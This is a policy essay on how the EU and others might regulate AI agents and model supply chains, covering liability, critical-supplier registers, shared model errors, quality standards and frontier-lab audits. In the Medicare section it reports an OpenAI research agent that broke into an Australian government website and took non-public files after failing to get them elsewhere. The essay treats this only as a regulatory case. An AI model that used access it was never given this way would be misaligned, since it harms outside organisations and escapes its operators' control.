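Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that EU legislators wrote the AI Act for systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and clearly separated roles. But an agent's risks depend heavily on its tools, its permissions and where it works.

In one of their examples, Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine. With improved models and a second agent acting as "CEO", the business did much better in Anthropic's offices than in an earlier trial. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The trials were small and the losses trivial, but an inspector who had seen only the successful one would have had a poor idea of the risk.

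The company that makes a model can't foresee every danger that arises when someone gives an agent particular tools. The deployer knows which tools the agent has, but may lack timely information about the model or the technical means to monitor and override it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that when agents from different companies interact, no single company can collect all the information needed to manage the risk. They suggest that the AI Office or another central body should pool what companies already report under the Act. This would help, but companies file few reports on agents that are neither high-risk nor built on a model with systemic risk.

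*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) focuses on companies, such as banks, that use AI agents in a regulated activity. The user sets the goal, but the agent chooses how to reach it and can use other AI systems, including untrustworthy ones. The bank may not know about a risk because a supplier keeps it confidential, because the supplier doesn't know about it either, or because it arises only when different companies' products interact. Stricter disclosure duties would mostly solve the first problem, but the other two require somebody to test the combined products.

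Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible but also hold suppliers responsible according to their contribution to the risk, their knowledge, their control and their ability to prevent harm. Microsoft, which sells AI agents and would be affected by such rules, funded the research. The proposal is fair in principle, but a regulator would need good records to apply it. If a bank's agent calls six services and makes a bad payment, someone has to find out which service returned the wrong information and whether the bank had set a spending limit.

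A regulator can assess an agent's permissions more easily than its behaviour. It can check in advance which files the agent can read, which systems it can change, how much it can spend and whether it can contact other agents. A hiring agent that can draft rejections but not send them can do less damage than one that can send them, whatever it plans. However, permissions set only an outer limit on what an agent can do, and that limit holds only if the agent can't get around it.

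Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI* that existing technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to connect to a service, but not who is legally responsible for what it does there. They propose a register that ties each agent to a person or company. The register could help a bank decide which agents to accept from its customers, but it would help less against an agent that breaks in.

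### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises documents released to parliament, which describe an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public files. The prime minister said in September investigators did not believe it had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

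The EU's roles help to show who was involved in this incident in Australia, although they did not apply to it. OpenAI made the model, built the agent and ran it, so it resembled a model provider, a system provider and a deployer. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, had no role in the value chain because it had not bought the agent, supplied anything for it or agreed to a test. Its position was closest to that of the job applicant in the CV case.

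Requiring suppliers and customers to share information with each other would therefore not have helped the agency. A classification based on intended purpose would probably have missed the danger too, since research into medical spending is not on the EU's high-risk list. The Act exempts testing before release but not real-world testing, so the exemption might not cover an agent that can reach real websites.

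OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency's staff first saw the email about a day and a half later, in an inbox for tips from the public. If OpenAI had been required to warn victims within 15 days of discovering a breach, the agency would have heard at least two weeks earlier. But OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the breach, and only closer monitoring of its agents could have shortened that delay.

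The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* examined reporting duties, regulation and criminal law. Its 18 recommendations include duties to report misaligned AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties". For this kind of incident, rules for the company that runs the agent seem more useful than a finer division of duties along the value chain. The rules should require the company to warn outsiders who never agreed to deal with it.

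### Mapping who depends on whom

Many companies with no connection to each other can depend on the same supplier. When Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, every business that had built a product on them lost access for almost three weeks. To anticipate such disruption, a regulator needs to know which companies depend on which suppliers.

Researchers have started to draw these maps. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), by Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, records 262 datasets, models and applications from 63 organisations, with 356 dependencies between them. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced how developers had adapted one model from another. They found that the documentation tended to get shorter with successive adaptations.

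Both maps rely mostly on public information, so a vendor that buys access to a model under a private contract may not appear on either. Neither map shows how many people a product affects. A regulator also needs contracts and customer numbers.

A regulator that counts only direct suppliers can badly underestimate concentration. Suppose 1,000 employers buy hiring tools from 40 vendors, and each vendor serves 25 of them. No vendor has more than 2.5% of the market, so the market looks diverse. But if 28 of the vendors use the same laboratory's model, 700 employers depend on that laboratory, and most of them may never have heard of it.

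### Critical suppliers to finance

The EU already has a way to find hidden dependence in finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The register includes important subcontractors. The three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets combine this information and designate suppliers as critical, using four criteria:

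- how much a large-scale failure of the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number of its financial customers and the value of their assets
- how many systemically important institutions rely on it, and how closely they are linked to other financial companies
- how far financial companies depend on it for critical or important functions, whether directly or through subcontractors
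- how hard it would be to replace, including the difficulty of moving data and work to another supplier.

A supplier has six weeks to respond before the authorities make a final decision. They published the first list, which names 19 companies, on 18 November 2025. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and firms such as SAP, Bloomberg and Deutsche Telekom. Several of these companies also sell access to AI models, but none of the 19 is mainly a model maker.

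One of the three authorities then oversees each critical supplier. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. The supplier can decline a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, however, national supervisors can order financial companies to stop using the supplier.

### Mistakes that models share

DORA's criteria focus on what would happen if a supplier stopped working properly. They don't measure whether a model that works as usual leads many employers to reject the same people.

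Suppose three employers' tools each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only one suitable applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the tools all make the same mistakes, one in ten is rejected by all three. An auditor who tested each tool separately would find a 10% error rate in both cases and could not tell them apart.

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues proposed measuring shared failures by dividing the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. If all three tools in the example rejected 2% of suitable applicants, the result would be 20. In their experiments, training systems on the same data reliably made shared failures more common. Building systems on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how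 developers adapted it. A map showing that two vendors use the same model therefore gives a regulator reason to test their tools together, but doesn't prove that the tools fail the same people.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also tended to make similar errors even when they came from different companies. Choosing different suppliers might therefore protect employers less than they expect.

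A more accurate tool can make overall results worse when many firms use it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a mathematical model of hiring. When each firm judges candidates in its own way, a good candidate whom one firm overlooks gets an independent second chance at another. If all the firms adopt the same algorithm, that second chance disappears, and the average quality of their hires can fall even though the algorithm is better than each firm's own judgement. The model shows that this can happen under certain assumptions, but not how often it happens in real labour markets.

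A regulator could measure the problem by sending the same realistic test CVs to many vendors' tools and counting the suitable candidates whom every tool rejects. It would have to use the settings that employers choose, since a different cut-off could change the result.

### Could the same method suit model makers?

DORA could already apply to a model maker if enough banks depended on it, because the law covers digital services in general. Outside finance, DORA's method would help identify widely used models that fall below the EU's compute threshold. It would also consider how easily customers could switch, which compute and user counts don't measure.

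When a regulator assesses how easily a company could switch AI models, it should count the time needed to test the replacement as well as the time needed to connect it. A vendor might connect its CV tool to another laboratory's model in an afternoon, then need two months to check that the rankings are still fair. Customers with their own copies of an open-weight model can keep using them if the developer closes down, so an outage is less of a worry, but every copy may still contain the same fault.

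The biggest obstacle is the lack of a register. Bank supervisors can require banks to list their contracts, but most employers that use hiring software have no such supervisor. The EU's database of high-risk systems could partly serve as a register if each provider had to name the underlying model and its version. Authorities would also need rough figures for how many people each tool assesses. Otherwise, a product with two customers would count as much as one used by half the country. Authorities should probably keep the full map of these connections confidential, since attackers could use it to choose which supplier to target first.

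Critical status should also bring broader oversight for models. DORA's overseers look mainly at whether a supplier can keep its service secure and running. For a model behind hundreds of hiring tools, they would also need to run shared tests for errors and make sure that customers are told about updates in advance. Otherwise, a laboratory could pass every inspection of its data centres while the hiring tools built on its model kept rejecting the same applicants.

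## What must a company show to prove it can manage the risk?

When an authority finds that hiring tools built on one model keep rejecting the same applicants, some company must be able to fix the problem. This ability is the company's risk-management capacity, and it is easier to examine in five parts: knowledge of the system, power to change or stop it, competent staff, money, and clear internal responsibility. Governments already ask companies about several of these. For example, the Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* advises organisations to define the skills and authority each accountable person needs and to give that person enough resources.

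The three companies in the CV case have very different gaps:

| Part of capacity | Laboratory | Vendor | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows the training data and test results, but little about how customers hire | Knows how the tool turns CVs into a ranking, but can't see the training data | Knows the jobs and how new staff perform, but not why a CV ranked low |
| Power to change or stop | Can retrain the model or cut off access to it | Can change its instructions to the model or withdraw the tool, but can't correct the original model | Can stop using the tool or read more CVs |
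| Competent staff | Has model testers, but perhaps no experts on recruitment | Has ten employees, none of whom can test for discrimination | Has experienced recruiters, but nobody who can test AI |
| Money | Has a large budget, though safety work competes with new products for it | Can afford little testing unless customers pay for it | Can pay for recruiters' time, but bought the tool to save it |
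| Clear responsibility | Must keep those who check the risk apart from those who profit from a release | May have one founder who both sells the tool and approves it | May leave HR, IT and the legal team each assuming that another team checks it |

A company can sometimes get the resources it lacks from outside. The vendor could hire an outside expert for a month, or negotiate a contract that guarantees notice of model updates. But money won't help it retrain a model that the laboratory refuses to change, and an expert on discrimination achieves little if the head of sales can ignore her findings.

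Most of this leaves records that a regulator can read, such as budgets, job descriptions and test reports, but a drill is a better test of the power to stop a system. If customers use the tool to rank a million CVs a year, or about 2,740 a day, a vendor that takes five days to switch off a faulty version would let it rank another 13,700 applicants, even if its written procedure looks good.

### The quality management duty

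Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, which is a set of written policies, procedures and instructions for keeping the product compliant. The article lists 13 elements, including design control, testing before and after development, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, incident reporting and record-keeping. The provider must also manage its resources, including the security of its supplies, and set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff.

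If a customer emails the vendor to complain that part-time workers always seem to rank low, the vendor's procedures should specify who logs the complaint, who repeats the tests, who can withdraw the current version and who warns other customers. Without these procedures, the email may sit in a salesperson's inbox for weeks.

In the CV case, only the vendor has this duty, unless the laboratory or the retailer also becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

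### The first European standard

The European standard for this duty is EN 18286:2026, *Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. European Parliament Research gives an October publication date, which matches the standard's citation in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert dates the citation to 14 October and attributes it to Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

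Since the citation, a provider that follows EN 18286 has been presumed to comply, chiefly with Article 17. A provider can still choose another method, but it must then show that the method is good enough.

The presumption covers only what the standard covers. In October, CEN and CENELEC were still developing the other standards for high-risk systems, on matters such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The vendor could therefore benefit from the presumption for how it runs its business but not for the accuracy of its tool.

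The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the first was cited in the Official Journal 41 months later. Providers of the listed high-risk uses then have less than 14 months to apply it before their duties begin in December 2027, and they will have even less time to apply the remaining standards.

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it reviews each finished standard and cites it only if the assessment is positive. Outsiders have a harder time following how the standards are drafted. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November to make the drafting more open. More openness might slow the remaining standards further, but it seems worth some delay because a company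 that follows a cited standard gets an advantage in any dispute with a regulator.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

Many AI companies already hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023. Before granting one, a certification body checks that the company has an AI policy, assigned roles, competent staff, and a process for assessing risks and impacts. It also checks that the company audits itself, has senior managers review the results, and corrects any faults. The standard lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any out.

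The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers. It also sets its own objectives and decides how much risk to accept, which is the main reason the certificate does not prove that a product is safe.

For example, suppose the vendor allows its tool's shortlisting rates for men and women with equivalent CVs to differ by up to ten percentage points. It tests the tool twice a year, finds a gap of nine points, records the result and reports it to management. The vendor could well earn its certificate, while an uncertified competitor sells a tool with a gap of one point. An applicant therefore can't tell from the certificate whether the ranking is fair, but the certificate is still useful to the retailer, because the vendor would probably notice if its gap rose to fifteen points.

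The EU decided not to build on this standard. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that in May 2024 the AI Office considered it only a partial match for the Act, so CEN and CENELEC wrote a new one. The draft of EN 18286 defined quality as compliance with the Act's obligations. A vendor following it would have to justify a ten-point gap under the law, not only under its own policy.

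That is an improvement, but the Act sets no maximum gap either, so a vendor could follow EN 18286 carefully and still set a poor limit. A company that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate needn't start again. Smith found that the draft had annexes matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001 and of ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management.

### The NIST framework

The best-known guide in the United States is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023. Companies follow it voluntarily, and NIST does not certify them. The framework groups risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage.

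To govern, the vendor would decide who is responsible for the CV tool and train them. To map, it would describe the tool's purpose, the people it affects and the parts from other companies. To measure, it would test the tool for accuracy and bias. To manage, it would decide which problems to fix first and make sure somebody can switch the tool off if it stops working as intended.

These functions cover all five parts of capacity in some form, and the framework is free to use. But NIST deliberately lets each organisation decide how much risk is tolerable, so a company can't pass or fail. A company could say it follows the framework after a year of testing or after a single meeting, so a regulator would need to see the test results.

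The vendor could sensibly use the NIST framework to work out what might go wrong, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to reassure customers outside the EU, and EN 18286 to gain the presumption of conformity within the EU. Much of the evidence would overlap. The OECD has matched the steps of its due diligence guidance to clauses of other frameworks, including a code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risk.

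### Who answers for the most capable models

If the laboratory's model has systemic risk, the company can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how it meets its duties. More than two dozen companies had signed the code by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Commitment 8 of the code divides responsibility for systemic risk within the company into four parts.

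| Responsibility | What it involves | Who could hold it at the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A risk committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks of particular models and responding to serious incidents | The heads of research and product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work | A chief risk officer |
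| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole arrangement is adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

Under the code, a company is presumed to have divided responsibilities properly if it follows this pattern as far as is appropriate to its risks. The chief risk officer must not also run research, product development or any other core business that could create the risk. If the head of product wants to release a model on Friday but the safety tests will take another two weeks, someone whose bonus depends on the release is badly placed to decide whether the tests matter. The code does not explicitly give the risk officer a veto, so the board committee needs to hear about the disagreement before the model is released.

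Commitment 8 also requires the company to give these people suitable resources: staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power can matter most. For example, if a full set of tests needs 500,000 chip-hours, a safety team with 100 chips would take about seven months to run it, and a team with 1,000 chips would take three weeks. A regulator that knows the planned release date can work out which of these teams could finish in time.

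The company must also promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples of evidence include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use, yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy, and no retaliation. These indicators are ambiguous on their own. If nobody at a laboratory reported a concern last year, there may have been no problems, or staff may have been afraid to speak. The survey helps to distinguish the two if employees trust that it is anonymous. Pay also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leadership and incentives often affect how risk policies work in practice.

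The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report released by the EU's Publications Office on 28 October, explains how to read these requirements. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because they need the most clarification. To interpret them, it considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies two general principles of EU law. Under proportionality, a measure should go no further than its aim requires, and under *effet utile*, lawyers prefer the reading that makes a rule work in practice. The report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for dividing the responsibilities.

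The method matters because a company could follow the wording without serving its purpose. Suppose the laboratory appoints a chief risk officer but tells her about new models only when it announces them publicly. It has filled the post, but she can't do the monitoring, so a reading based on purpose would count this as a failure. The same approach would let a laboratory with 40 employees combine some jobs that a large one should keep separate. The code itself lets smaller companies assign oversight to one board member instead of a committee.

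Experience with ordinary corporate governance doesn't seem to be enough to show that a company can manage AI risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Microsoft at 25% and Amazon at 21% on governance, below OpenAI at 35% and Anthropic at 49%. These scores are based on what the companies wrote in their safety frameworks, and a company may well do more or less than it writes down.

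An organisation chart also leaves out the judgements that the people on it make. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, points out that a laboratory has to decide what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, but is not required to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This would fit well with Commitment 8, since a regulator could ask which of the four groups made each choice.

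Following the code carries less legal weight than following EN 18286. A laboratory can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that this brings no presumption of compliance. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

### What the retailer must show

The retailer doesn't need a quality management system, but it must be able to show that competent people oversee the tool. Under the AI Act, the vendor must design the tool so that a recruiter can understand its limits, interpret or disregard a ranking, and stop the tool, and the retailer must make sure its recruiters can do these things.

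Training certificates are the easiest evidence to produce and probably the weakest. A recruiter may know that people tend to trust a computer's answer and still have no time to question it. If the retailer fills 50 vacancies a month and recruiters read 20 low-ranked CVs for each, at three minutes a CV, the extra reading takes 50 hours a month, or nearly a third of a full-time job. Staff schedules should include that time.

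A company's records can also show the results of human oversight. An authority could ask how often in the past year a recruiter interviewed somebody from outside the top 20. If this never happened across 600 vacancies, recruiters may be allowed to disagree with the ranking, but they aren't doing so. A good ranking needs fewer disagreements, so there is no correct number, and the authority would also want to know how low-ranked candidates did when recruiters met them.

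A retailer also has to know which AI it uses. The first question in the UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool*, a voluntary self-assessment, is whether the organisation keeps a record of the AI systems it develops and uses. Without such a record, a company can't oversee a chatbot that one of its recruiters has quietly started using to compare candidates.

### Should small firms get lighter rules?

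The EU makes allowances for small and medium-sized companies, which have fewer than 250 employees and limited revenue or assets. They can submit simplified technical documentation, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps", as the European Commission explains. These companies can have up to 749 employees. A company's quality management need only be proportionate to its size, but it must provide the same level of protection.

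Small and medium-sized companies also face lower maximum fines. Most fines for providers are capped at €15 million or 3% of annual revenue, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. For a vendor with annual revenue of €2 million, the cap is €60,000.

The argument for these allowances is that some compliance costs are fixed, so they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. In an invented example, a quality management system costs this vendor €100,000 a year, or 5% of its revenue. A competitor with revenue of €200 million might spend €1 million, or 0.5%. If the rules drive small vendors out of the market, more employers will rely on the same few vendors, and an applicant whom one tool misjudges will have fewer chances with another. When the EU was drafting its code for general-purpose models, ACT (2024), a trade group for app developers,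 asked for clearly defined measures for smaller companies and ready-made templates for documentation and risk assessment.

However, a vendor's size makes no difference to an applicant who loses a job because of its tool. Headcount is also a poor measure of how many people software affects. A ten-person vendor with 250 customers that each receive 4,000 applications a year would rank a million applications a year. An industrial company with 5,000 staff that builds a tool for its own 2,000 applicants affects far fewer people but gets none of the allowances. Small vendors are also the most likely to lack the staff and knowledge that the rules are meant to ensure.

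The objection is convincing for safety tests but much less so for paperwork. A vendor needs about 900 test CVs for each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between shortlisting rates of 20% and 15%, by the usual statistical standard. That number depends on the size of the gap, not the size of the company, so a small vendor shouldn't be allowed to use only 50. If ranking a CV costs five cents, ranking all 1,800 costs only €90. A short form could record the result as well as a long one.

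Finding someone who can write realistic test CVs, interpret the gap and work out what to change is expensive, and templates don't replace that skill. Governments could help by paying for shared testing services that small vendors can use, but a vendor that still can't find anyone competent to test its hiring tool shouldn't sell it. Governments could also base any remaining allowances on how many people a product affects.

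## How can outsiders check what a company says about itself?

The vendor that tests its ranking tool on 1,800 CVs also writes the report, so readers have to trust that it ran the tests as described and didn't leave out a bad result. Outsiders can reduce the need for trust by using stricter arrangements. In the least demanding one, the company declares that its product complies and nobody checks. In a stricter one, the company must register the declaration, answer an authority's written questions, or let an expert it has hired examine the product. In the strictest, inspectors who don't depend on the company decide what to look at. Each step costs more and requires the company to reveal more.

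### Which systems need a notified body

A notified body is an organisation, often a private testing company, that an EU member state has approved to assess products. Article 43 of the AI Act determines which high-risk systems need one. In seven of the eight areas on the high-risk list, including employment, credit and education, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. The CV tool's vendor checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act and signs the declaration, and no outsider has to review the tool before it goes on sale.

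Biometrics is the exception. A company that sells remote identification software can assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards, or specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements. Otherwise a notified body must do the assessment. By October 2026 the Official Journal had cited only the standard on quality management, so a biometrics company could not yet avoid outside assessment by relying on standards alone. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

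AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that the product law requires. If that law calls for a notified body, the same body also checks whether the AI meets the AI Act's requirements.

A notified body can see much more than a customer can. Under Annex VII, it examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, can get access to the training and test data, and can run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can demand access to the trained model only after it has exhausted other reasonable ways to check compliance.

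According to Recital 125 of the Act, limiting the use of notified bodies is suitable for an initial phase, partly because certifiers lack experience with this kind of AI. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, but it must consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. Hiring seems a good area to add, because rejected applicants never see the ranking and so can't report that it looks wrong.

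The EU's public database gives outsiders a little more information. The Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal, published in November 2025, would have stopped requiring providers to register listed systems that they judge not to be high-risk. Amnesty International's open letter *Safeguard the AI Act* welcomed that Parliament and the Council restored this requirement in their negotiating positions, and the final amendment kept it. An entry still contains only what the provider chose to write, but an authority can learn from it that the system exists.

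### Four levels of audit for frontier developers

Notified bodies don't assess general-purpose models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that private auditors use confidential information to examine the companies that build the most capable of these models. The proposal focuses on closed models no more than a year behind the best. It doesn't cover a company that only builds on another's model, like the CV tool's vendor. However, Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model.

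They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust.

| Level and length | What the auditor sees | What it can conclude | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on and off, plus an organisation chart and the company's written statements | Standard tests found no glaring problem | Practice that differs from the documents, undisclosed models | $300,000–$600,000 |
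| AAL-2: months | Internal safety documents, samples of training logs, compute records, past incidents and staff from several departments | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and staff followed procedure in the sampled areas | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3: several years | The inner workings of all models, training data, any process or decision, and continuous monitoring | The company has no large undisclosed training run | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
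| AAL-4: continuous | Tamper-evident logs, the hardware, and sites inspected at short notice | The company is complying even if it has every reason to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately, and noted that some other industries wouldn't consider such a limited check an audit. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in standard methods and ways to protect their secrets. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

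To see what AAL-2 would add, suppose a laboratory has run 200 safety tests and misreported 10 of them. An auditor who repeats 20 tests at random has about a two-in-three chance of repeating at least one of the 10. If the laboratory misreported only one test, the chance falls to one in ten. Random sampling is therefore much better at finding sloppy work than a single deliberate lie. The auditor can improve the odds by always repeating the tests that the release decision depended on.

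Auditors can look for a secret model by comparing a laboratory's computing capacity with its records of how that capacity was used. Under the European Commission's assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chip, a laboratory with 50,000 of them can do about 6.4 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in 30 days. If its records account for only 80% of that capacity, the rest is enough to train an undisclosed model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Broken or idle chips might explain the gap, so it is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove anything. Compute records are also hard to verify, and at the lower levels auditors would mostly have to accept the company's figures.

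### Why auditing one product isn't enough

An auditor can assess a product correctly and still misjudge the company, because a developer usually has many models at once and an internal version may have fewer safeguards than the one on sale. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare website was an internal one, so even a perfect audit of the public ChatGPT would have missed it.

Brundage and colleagues describe other ways an auditor can be misled. The company may connect the model to a new tool or relax a filter a week after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company may also protect its public API but store the model's weights on a poorly secured server, where a thief could steal them and run the model without any of the safeguards.

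They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computers and how it makes decisions. Auditors would state the assumptions behind their findings, which would lapse when those assumptions no longer held. They might review governance once or twice a year, look again after each major release, and use software to monitor changes in the model's behaviour. This division of effort is sensible, but a company that releases a model every few weeks would almost always be under audit.

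### Independence, secrecy and scarce experts

The audited company normally chooses and pays the auditor. This is a familiar problem in accounting, but it's worse where auditors have so few potential clients. An auditor that worked for six frontier developers at equal fees would lose a sixth of its income if it upset one of them and lost the contract.

The paper's remedies include publishing financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. That seems the most important change, because disclosure reveals a conflict of interest without removing it. Developers could pay into a common fund, for example, and a public body could assign the auditors. The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled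 on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so it would be better if somebody else had the final say on the standards.

Developers have good reasons to limit access, since an auditor could leak a model's weights or carry one client's methods to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest working on the company's premises, or using secure computing environments in which the auditor can test a model without copying it and the company can't watch the tests. OpenMined has tried its software for this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it. This rule takes almost no effort to apply and removes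 much of the reward for hiding things, provided the auditor publishes at least a summary.

The shortage of experts is harder to fix. If an AAL-2 audit took six specialists four months, yearly audits of 15 developers would need 30 full-time specialists. That isn't many people, but the developers want to hire the same ones. The paper proposes formal accreditation and suggests that lead auditors bring in subcontractors for subjects such as biosecurity. Both would help. But waiting periods for former employees would make the shortage worse, since they exclude the people who most recently worked inside a laboratory and know where to look. For the next few years, it may be wiser to let former employees join audits of companies they never worked for.

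### Registers and licensed private regulators

A government can only inspect models it knows about. *AI Model Registries* (2024) argues that registration would show governments what leading models can do, which ones a rule covers, and where they might need new rules. It found that the early national schemes fell well short of registers in other industries. A register doesn't check companies' claims, but inspectors can compare those claims with chip records, and it is easier to punish a company for a false entry than for saying nothing.

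Another proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), is for governments to license private companies as regulators. The government sets the required outcomes, and the regulators sell their services to the companies they regulate. The regulators compete on matters such as price and method, but each must achieve the outcomes to keep its licence. For hiring tools, the required outcome might be a maximum gap between the shortlisting rates of men and women with equivalent CVs.

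The government still needs enough expertise to judge whether a regulator has succeeded. For hiring, it could send out test CVs, but disasters are too rare to serve as a measure. A developer with a 5% chance of causing one each year has a 77% chance of causing none in five years, so its regulator could look excellent by luck.

*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that the information needed to judge a frontier model's safety, including the model itself, is probably too valuable and sensitive to share with small private regulators. This is a strong objection to having many small regulators. It applies less to a few large ones with government-grade security, but they would compete less, and competition is supposed to be the main benefit of private regulation.

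*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system of certification. A developer could submit to a government-authorised private body, which would certify that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models couldn't sue the developer for compensation under tort law. Several bodies would compete, with safeguards to keep them from lowering their standards to attract developers.

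How many developers join would depend on how much they fear being sued. If certification cost $5 million, a company that expected to pay $50 million a year over misuse would join, while one that expected to pay $1 million would not. The proposal also gives up a source of information, because lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents. It would make up for that loss only if the private bodies saw at least as much as a court would and published enough for outsiders to notice if one of these bodies was lenient.

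### What public ratings measure

Outsiders without special access can still compare what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, gives 13 companies one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy. The indicators cover what a company discloses about how it built its main model, the model itself and how people use it. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had also changed many of the indicators.

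In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a panel of outside experts grades companies. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and used 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The panel relied on public material and companies' answers to a survey. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI much more capable than people.

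| Company | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Not graded |
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ |
| Google | 41 | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D |
| Meta | 31 | D |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− |
| xAI | 14 | D |

A transparency score measures how much a company discloses, whether or not the facts are reassuring. A company that discloses alarming test results can score higher than one that tests carefully and publishes nothing. IBM's score of 95 means that outsiders can find out a lot about its model, but they would still have to read the material to decide whether the model is safe.

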